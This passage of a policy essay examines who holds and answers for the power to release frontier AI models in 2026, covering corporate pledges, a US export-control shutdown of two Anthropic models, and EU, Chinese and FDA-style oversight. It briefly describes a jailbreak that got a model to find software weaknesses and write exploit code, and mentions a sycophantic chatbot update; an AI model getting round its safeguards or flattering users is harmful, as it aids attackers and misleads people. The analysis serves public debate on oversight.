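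The audits led companies to change their programs but not to withdraw any from the market. The release question was whether the police should use face recognition at all, and greater accuracy could even make them more eager to buy it. Amazon disputed the 2019 findings and did not suspend police use of its face recognition until June 2020, initially for one year, amid nationwide protests over the killing of George Floyd. By then, Congress was considering limits on the technology.

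Auditing a frontier model in 2026 is harder. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the fault may be a useful ability, such as finding weaknesses in software, that the developer can't remove without making the model worse.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 are a test of promises made with almost none of the six conditions in place. They covered matters such as testing models before release, protecting the weights from theft and reporting publicly on risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 signatories using what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

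The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year later than the first group, scored lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was about 17 percent. One passage of the paper gives that average as 22.9 percent, but the lower figure fits the individual company scores.

The answers to individual questions reveal more than the averages do. They show that companies were most forthcoming when disclosure also advertised their products. Every company had reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

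The scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has a good reason not to explain in detail how it guards its model weights. The scores can also overstate what a company did. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. The study has no scores from before 2023, so it can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the second group, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

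The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments and no penalty for breaking them. The commitments were also vague, such as a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams. Two researchers scored every company independently and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, largely because the commitments were ambiguous. A regulator would struggle to enforce a commitment if two people who have studied the same documents can't agree on whether a company kept it. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they did about each one and whether they would have done it anyway. That last claim would be hard to check, but the report would at least give critics something specific to dispute.

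### Anthropic removes its pledge to pause

Anthropic's own promise was more precise than the one the White House wrote. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to test its models for dangerous abilities, hold back any that were too risky for its safeguards, and pause development if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this pledge on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

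Anthropic now committed to pausing only when G in the formula was small. A developer with a long lead loses little by waiting. The old pledge mattered most when rivals were close, because that is when a company motivated only by gain would not pause.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful company might take the lead, and the public would be no safer. Keeping a pledge on paper that Anthropic no longer intended to honor would also have misled people who relied on it, so changing it may have given them a more accurate picture. The company also offered more information in return, through regular risk reports and published plans for its safety work. But Anthropic gave up a firmer standard for more disclosure, which the formula suggests is usually a bad trade for the public. The early results were not encouraging, since METR criticized the February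 risk report.

California's attorney general could not have prevented the rewrite. SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months, but it doesn't prohibit a developer from weakening its own safety framework. It also may not have applied to the pledge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. California can hold the company to the first document, but its more ambitious promises are in the second.

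Consumer-protection law was not much help either. It can punish a company for claiming to follow a policy that it secretly breaks, but Anthropic changed its policy openly. Customers could have left, but few businesses choose a model because of what its maker promises to do in a future emergency.

The people best placed to object to the rewrite were inside the company. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving changes. The trustees could not veto changes under this procedure, although they could have tried to replace the directors they elect. The rewrite took effect whether or not they opposed it. Nobody outside the company had a right to a hearing beforehand, and the public had no way to reverse the change afterwards.

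OpenAI gave up some of its freedom to change its own rules when it signed its memorandum with California. Anthropic could similarly have given someone else the power to hold it to its pledge, for instance through a contract that only the Trust could release it from.

Amodei makes a weaker version of the pledge in his November essay. He believes that people can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong and then bring itself to stop. The old policy was an attempt to solve this problem by deciding in advance which test results would count.

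### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic held models back anyway. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced several delays in one essay, and some news reports conflated them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage about releases. Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, because it had found that they were not as good as it thought more capable models required. It had also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

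The six weeks in the headlines refer to a delay in training Anthropic's next model. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. The delay will probably postpone a release eventually, but the pause that held back finished models was the one for the classifiers, which received much less attention.

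*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the blog Tech Trenches, is the most thorough sceptical account, and it questions how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause happened. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Anthropic also kept releasing products, launching Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed that it would delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, so investors had read about the delay as a risk before the public came to see it as an act of responsibility.

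The prospectus is also good evidence that the training delay was real, as Tech Trenches accepts, because investors can sue over a false statement in it. Anthropic also made staffing changes that would be expensive to fake. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The blog also underrates METR's staff inside Anthropic, who could probably notice if a training run started early. They would have more trouble judging whether a launch was delayed because of the classifiers or because the product wasn't ready.

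How much the delays hurt Anthropic is uncertain. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened that day. Investors may have decided that caution was good for business, or that six weeks hardly mattered. They may also have been reacting to the index provider MSCI, which was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close and so obliging some funds to buy it. If investors do reward a short delay, then G was small and the pause is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when waiting would hurt it badly. Mythos, which the company held back from February to June, is better evidence. In October, Amodei said this had probably lost Anthropic a good part of a lead of several months.

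No outsider is known to have required any of this. Amodei said the training delay was proactive and that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. But the company was under pressure. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters stood outside its San Francisco offices, demanding a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. The Democrats had also just won the House of Representatives, and their leader had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority.

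These people may well have influenced Anthropic, but none of them could order it to wait or make it explain a refusal. Only a government using its powers over a company, or the people who already ran or controlled Anthropic, could have required the pause. The election might still have affected the decision through the formula, because a company that expects a law next year has reason to act now as if r had already risen. Amodei would presumably say that c was enough. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is better, and the difference matters because an expected law may never pass and a chief executive may change his mind.

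Anthropic's own finding that its classifiers were too weak led to the pause on releases. The finding met the condition about timing, and the people who received it could understand it. But Anthropic set the standard, judged its own performance and will decide when the classifiers are good enough. Outsiders could not dispute its judgment without knowing how many dangerous requests the classifiers missed and how many misses would be acceptable.

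Anthropic's new rule about training has the same weakness. For 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety research, and it decides which projects qualify. Tech Trenches notes that the essay mentions nobody who will check whether Anthropic follows the 14-day rule or publish a record of its compliance.

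Amodei writes in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he asks for a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days instead of 14. Before the share sale, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus, on his blog thezvi, that Anthropic would do most of its slowing down only when the whole industry did. The November delays went further than that, but Johnson reads the essay as a sign that the company still won't hold back while competitors overtake it. If a competitor launches a much stronger model before the classifiers are ready, Anthropic will have a strong reason to decide they are good enough. METR could publicly disagree, but it couldn't extend the pause.

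## When a government decides whether a model is released

In the US, the EU and China, a government official can now decide whether a model is released, and somebody has to be able to question that official as well as the company. Anthropic chose to pause its releases in November 2026, but five months earlier the US Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models three days after their launch. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. The European Commission has been able to restrict models since August 2026, and China has required AI services to pass an assessment before opening to the public since 2023.

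| | United States, order of June 2026 | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials can act | At any time, by letter to one company | Once a model is on the market | Before a service opens to the public, and afterwards |
| Reasons | In a private letter that journalists obtained | In writing, to the developer | The regulator publishes approvals but not refusals |
| Hearing for the developer | No duty to hold one | At least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent | Contact with the regulator during the assessment |
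| Hearing for outsiders | None | Expert panel; complaints from companies that build on the model | Public comment on draft rules; complaints from users |
| Appeal | Courts, on narrow grounds | EU courts | Administrative review and courts, in principle |

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

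*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, told several departments to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The published reasons were general ones about national security and cyber defence.

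The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. He consults other officials, but the order doesn't require him to consult anyone outside the government. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes this arrangement as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

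The order expressly does not authorise requiring a licence to release a model. It gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer cannot sue under it for a decision by the NSA that it thinks misjudged its model, and a hospital that fears the model cannot sue under it either. But the order does not change any agency's existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

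### The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and their report reached the government.

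At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models off for everybody.

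Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The public learned this from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak to the company only verbally.

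David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted only when Anthropic refused. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". This is compatible with Lutnick's reason, since a foreign intelligence service would want a model whose safeguards it could get around.

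The danger from the jailbreak depends on what it let attackers do that they couldn't already do with publicly available models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same weaknesses. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if the result is right, Commerce withdrew two models over something attackers could do with others still on sale. The government published no assessment that would let outsiders judge who was right.

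Lutnick consulted few people outside his department, as far as the public record shows. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. He said such letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export-licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), he said assessing models was the job of CAISI, which is also part of Commerce. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and repaired versions of Fable's safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have formed this view only after the order. If it already held this view, its researchers thought better of the safeguards than the order suggests.

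The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny this account, but told the committee, "It wasn't based on a phone call." A warning from Amazon's researchers led to a worldwide shutdown within three days of the launch, whoever passed it on. An ordinary security researcher with the same finding would probably have struggled to get it to the commerce secretary.

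### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes a second letter that let listed organisations use Mythos 5, as well as foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Four days later, he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

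Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new misuse classifier. It says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quickly report serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Lutnick had said the controls would be lifted only in return for promises about security.

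The government obtained a continuing role in Anthropic's launches through a negotiation that the public could not follow, although Congress had passed no law creating that role. Anthropic calls the outcome a "constructive resolution", but a company could hardly be expected to say anything else about officials who could shut down its next model.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used export-control law, which lets the government restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without consulting the public. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes that this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls over access to an AI model.

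The regulation Lutnick cited fits the order poorly. It concerns military-intelligence use by people and organizations from certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order cut off foreign nationals from everywhere, including civilians in countries such as Canada. Lutnick also cited a law on temporary controls for emerging technology, which gives him a broader legal basis.

A more basic difficulty is that Fable's users never receive the model. They send a question to Anthropic's computers and get an answer back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the technology. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

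Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay in the Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. With a lot of effort, people can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules still don't treat handing over that version as a release of the source code.

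Rozenshtein finds the government's legal case more plausible. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as those that help somebody build tools for cyberattacks. But most people ask Fable about other things, so a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if the safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. House members presumably thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

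### What Congress and the courts could do

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Anthropic's Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, before Anthropic did. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

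Such a suit is harder than most challenges to a federal agency. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review, in which a judge asks whether an agency had good reasons and followed a fair procedure. A challenger mostly has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion therefore argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute, and that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from control.

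Legion dropped its case after the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page by Legion's lawyers. No court decided whether the company was right. Dropping the case was sensible for Legion, but the government's claim to the power remains untested, and the next company to get such a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

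On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick a letter with questions that the government had not answered in public (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the fault, who would decide to restore access, and by what criteria. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the legally required public-notice process for controlling emerging technologies. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered to hear secret evidence in a classified meeting, which shows that officials can keep evidence from the public and still explain their decision to Congress.

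Kessler's hearing came after the ban had ended, too late to affect those two models, but he had to explain part of the procedure on the record. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. This was a real threat because the bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

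### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day as the partial return of Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI postponed the full public launch and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. It shared the partners' identities with the government but not with the public, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

The government issued no order that a court could have reviewed. OpenAI agreed to officials' request after showing them its plans and what the models could do. It said this was the best route to broader availability "in the coming weeks", while officials worked out a repeatable process under the executive order, but warned that this level of government oversight should not become permanent. Neither OpenAI's explanation nor the executive order included a test that GPT-5.6 had to pass before everyone could use it.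 The arrangement did not hold OpenAI back for long, and by September the company was launching a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra.

It is hard to call this request purely voluntary when Commerce had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier. When Kessler was asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

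Sam Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." His objection has merit, even though he had a commercial reason to make it and OpenAI itself chose who could study GPT-2 in 2019. A company with early access to a strong model can repair its software before its competitors can, and officials who choose the customers could reward their friends. Publishing the list of customers, with the reasons for each choice, would reduce that danger, though a few names might need to be withheld because they would help an attacker.

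### The framework nobody outside can read

The government finished its voluntary framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it. The executive order had classified the test of cyber capabilities and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

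Participating companies were consulted more than anyone else on the White House framework for testing AI models, since they saw a draft and sent back edits. Even they could not photograph the final version when officials presented it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that this version included no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the attack on Hugging Face. At about the same time, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the text was still unpublished.

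According to details leaked to Axios, the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, and it doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open-weight models, although these most need examining before release.

There are good reasons to keep the test itself classified. A foreign government could learn from it what American officials worry about, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Neither risk justifies keeping the public from knowing how long a review lasts, who can object to the result or what happens to a model that fails. Semafor compares the framework unfavourably with drug approval and car testing, which are not secret. It adds that the government may have little worth hiding yet, because the methods are so new. If so, publishing the unfinished framework would do little harm and might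 draw useful criticism.

### The argument over a government veto

The best argument for letting a government intervene is that a developer may be wrong about its own model, or may know it is dangerous and release it anyway. The government may also have intelligence about foreign attackers that it cannot share with a company. It can act within hours, as it did in June, and a hosted model can go back online if the concern turns out to be unfounded. Losing one chatbot for 18 days is a small harm compared with a serious attack on a hospital or a power grid.

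Anthropic accepts much of this. In an essay published shortly before the June order, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic complained that the order's procedure lacked transparency, fairness and technical facts.

Others who favour oversight made the same objection more sharply. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose writer had supported earlier attempts to regulate AI, called export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for a standard way to evaluate models and for remedies in proportion to the problem. In this case, officials might have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique that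 Amazon had found, and shut the models down only if Anthropic failed.

A shutdown can also reduce safety. CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, points out that people who defend computer systems lost the models too. It adds that Chinese competitors gained ground while American customers abroad learned that Washington could cut them off without warning. The loss to defenders was probably modest, because they still had other capable models. But attackers could use those models too, so if Anthropic's tests were right, the ban can't have done much to stop them.

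The order also came during a political fight. The Pentagon had earlier tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, but a published standard applied to every developer would have given him a way to show that he hadn't.

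### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission gained its full enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, with access through an API or to the source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can impose the same turnover-based fines as for a breach of the disclosure duties.

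The act doesn't require a developer to get the Commission's permission before launching a model. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the level of computing power at which the act presumes a systemic risk, which can happen during training. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but this power matters mainly once the model is on the European market, which is too late to undo an open-weight release.

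The developer has much better protection than Anthropic had in June. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. Before adopting the measure, it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, but it can act sooner in urgent cases. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's answer. The developer can challenge either decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel a measure and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

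Ten working days is two weeks, almost as long as the whole American ban. That would be far too slow for a model that was actually helping people attack hospitals, so much depends on how readily the Commission calls a case urgent. The Commission can also accept binding promises from a developer after a "structured dialogue", and it would probably settle most disputes this way. The result might be a deal like Anthropic's with Lutnick, but with legal force and a formal decision.

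Outsiders have two main ways to start a case. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission an alert about a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain if its developer breaks the rules. People harmed by a model can write to the Commission but have no comparable right. Most people cannot challenge a decision in the EU's courts either, because they would have to show that it affects them directly and individually. The public may also see little of an evaluation, since the Commission has to protect trade secrets and security interests.

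By autumn 2026, the Commission was not widely known to have used these powers to fine a developer or force a model's withdrawal. This is weak evidence of how well the powers work, because they were only a few months old and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission may be privately making developers change their models, as regulators often do. If so, outsiders can't judge whether it asked for enough.

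### China's assessment before a public launch

China intervenes earlier. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register. In practice, this covers most chatbots. A developer applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the national office also reviews the application before the service can open.

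The tests mainly concern what a model says, so a model could do well on them and still be very good at breaking into computers. Under a 2024 technical guideline, which has since become a national standard, a developer prepares at least 2,000 questions about risks such as undermining the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.

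The regulator published a draft of the rules in April 2023, took comments from outsiders for a month, and softened several demands in response. The draft had required developers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, while the final version asked them to improve it. The final version also exempted models that companies develop or use without offering a service to the public. This exemption helps researchers, but it also means the Measures don't cover a company's internal deployment of a dangerous model.

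Members of the public can complain to a provider or to the authorities about a service that is already running, but they have no formal part in approving a new one. Complaining is also unlikely to get people a chatbot that discusses forbidden political subjects, because the rules require content to uphold "core socialist values". The regulator here uses a published rule to exclude political claims from the decision, while the American government excludes people mainly by not disclosing its rule.

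A developer whose application fails could in principle ask for administrative review or sue under China's general administrative law. No AI company is known to have done either over a refused registration. A company that sued would be challenging the regulator whose approval it needs for its next service, in courts that answer to the Communist Party. The regulator publishes lists of the services it has approved, more than 300 by the end of 2024, but refused services don't appear on them, so the public can't tell a refused service from one that never applied.

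## How companies differ from states as holders of the power to release

In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, both kept Claude models from the public. Amodei could do so because his company owns the models, and Lutnick because he claimed a power that Congress had given his department. The public has different, incomplete ways of holding each of them to account.

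| | Company | State (mainly the United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Ownership of the model | Constitution and statutes |
| Answers to | Board and shareholders | Legislature, courts and voters |
| Duty to give reasons | Little beyond safety disclosures | Normal, with exceptions for security |
| Access to records | What it publishes or a court orders it to produce | Requests under freedom-of-information law, with exemptions |
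| Removal from office | By the board or whoever controls the votes | By a superior, the legislature or voters |
| Judicial review | Did the company break a law or contract? | Did officials have the power, and did they use it properly? |
| Leaving | Easy for customers, impossible for bystanders | Residents would have to emigrate |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets | Classified information |
| Expertise | Employs most of the people who know the model | Employs few, and relies on the developer for access |
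| Speed | Days | Anything from an hour to a year |
| Competitors | Can take its customers within weeks | None at home, but officials worry about other countries |

### Reasons, records and removal

A company needs no particular justification for releasing a model if no law forbids it, but an official can act only with legal authority and must justify stopping the release. If an American agency's decision is challenged in court, the agency normally has to defend it with the reasons it gave at the time. By contrast, judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest.

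Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but nobody has a similar right to OpenAI's records. A test result that a developer gives to the government does not automatically become public either. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have exempted developers' assessment reports from these requests, according to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation. California's SB 53 has a similar exemption, which also covers whistleblowers' reports. Companies are more candid in confidential reports, and a public report might help an attacker. But the exemptions also let the government learn a great deal about a model without the public learning any of it.

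Voters can remove a government, but they have to judge everything it did at once. In one exit poll after the midterm elections of November 2026, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. People who live near a data center can vote on it, but a model has no location, and many of the people it affects live in other countries.

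A company's board can dismiss a chief executive much faster than voters can dismiss a president, if outsiders do not interfere. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November, amid a scandal that raised security concerns. Five days later, the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to do so, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia's board was not deciding on a model, but an AI developer's board could face the same pressure if it wanted to dismiss its chief executive.

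Customers can leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a country, which is a check on the company. But the ability to leave doesn't help people who were never customers, and it works badly when a state makes the decision for people abroad. A Canadian programmer who lost Claude Fable 5 in June could not vote against Lutnick, and switching to another American model would have left her just as exposed to his next order.

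Competition may be the most important difference. While Anthropic was holding back new models in the autumn, Google launched four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A regulator doesn't lose business to a laxer regulator, so it can wait for an answer. It can also make every company wait, which no single company can do. But a government can only stop a release. It can't order a company to launch a useful model that the company is withholding for a bad reason.

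### How a drug regulator decides in public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes decisions that resemble the decision to release an AI model. It decides whether a company can sell a product that might help many people and harm others, and the company knows far more about the product than anyone else.

The company first submits its trial data, which FDA doctors and statisticians analyse for themselves. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the agency must either refer it to an advisory committee of outside experts or explain in its decision letter why it did not. The agency announces the committee's meeting at least 15 days ahead and publishes the briefing papers at least two working days ahead. At the meeting, which is open to the public, the company and the agency present their cases, members of the public get time to speak, often about an hour, and the experts cast advisory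 votes and explain them. If the agency approves the drug, it must publish its reviews, including a summary of disagreements among its staff and how it resolved them.

OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' unease. Under rules like the FDA's, anyone could have read about that unease before the launch, and someone who had watched a relative become dependent on a chatbot could have spoken at a public hearing. OpenAI could still have launched the update, but it would have had to overrule its testers publicly and name whoever made the decision.

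The FDA has sometimes failed patients even with all this in place. In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. One of two large trials suggested a benefit and the other did not. Ten of its eleven members voted that the favourable trial was not adequate as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. An FDA statistician had reached the same conclusion in the briefing papers. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, on the ground that it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The FDA had not asked the committee whether this was a good enough reason. Three members resigned, and a congressional investigation later found that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen.

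The committee did not stop the approval, but critics, doctors and insurers could read and draw on its vote and the statistician's dissent. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid for the drug only in clinical trials, and Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug. When a company overrules its own testers and launches a model, outsiders have no such record of the disagreement.

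The FDA has approved other drugs besides aducanumab after an advisory committee objected. In a *JAMA Health Forum* study of committee votes from 2010 to 2021, Daval and colleagues (2023) found that the agency approved nearly every drug its committees favoured and about a third of those they opposed. It also consulted them less often over time, with 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Industry fees pay for much of the cost of drug reviews, so the agency, like the evaluators, depends on the companies whose products it assesses.

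For decades the public also learned little about the FDA's refusals to approve drugs. The agency began publishing its refusal letters in bulk only in 2025. Lurie and colleagues (2015), writing in the *BMJ*, compared 61 of these letters with the companies' announcements and found that the announcements covered only about one in seven of the letters' points. When a developer explains in a sentence or two why it withheld its own model, that account may be similarly incomplete.

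Caution can also harm the public. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters because people were dying while they waited for drugs. A standard FDA review still takes about ten months after the agency accepts an application, which is longer than some AI models stay in use, so the full procedure would suit few model releases. Developers could much more easily publish the main evidence and the internal dissent two days before a launch, and they could leave out anything that would help an attacker.

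### Grant and Keohane's seven mechanisms

The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane distinguish two models of accountability in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005). In the delegation model, those who hold power answer to the people who gave it to them, while in the participation model they answer to the people their decisions affect. An elected government can satisfy both at home, since its voters gave it power and live under its laws. A company's shareholders appoint its directors, but the people harmed by its model may not be shareholders.

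Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms for punishing abuses of power even where there are no elections. They had international bodies in mind, but the list fits release decisions well.

| Mechanism | Who judges | Over a company | Over a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Strong over staff, weak over a chief executive who controls the votes | Strong over officials, absent for a president |
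| Supervisory | Another organisation with authority over it | California's attorney general over OpenAI's structure | Congress over the Commerce Department |
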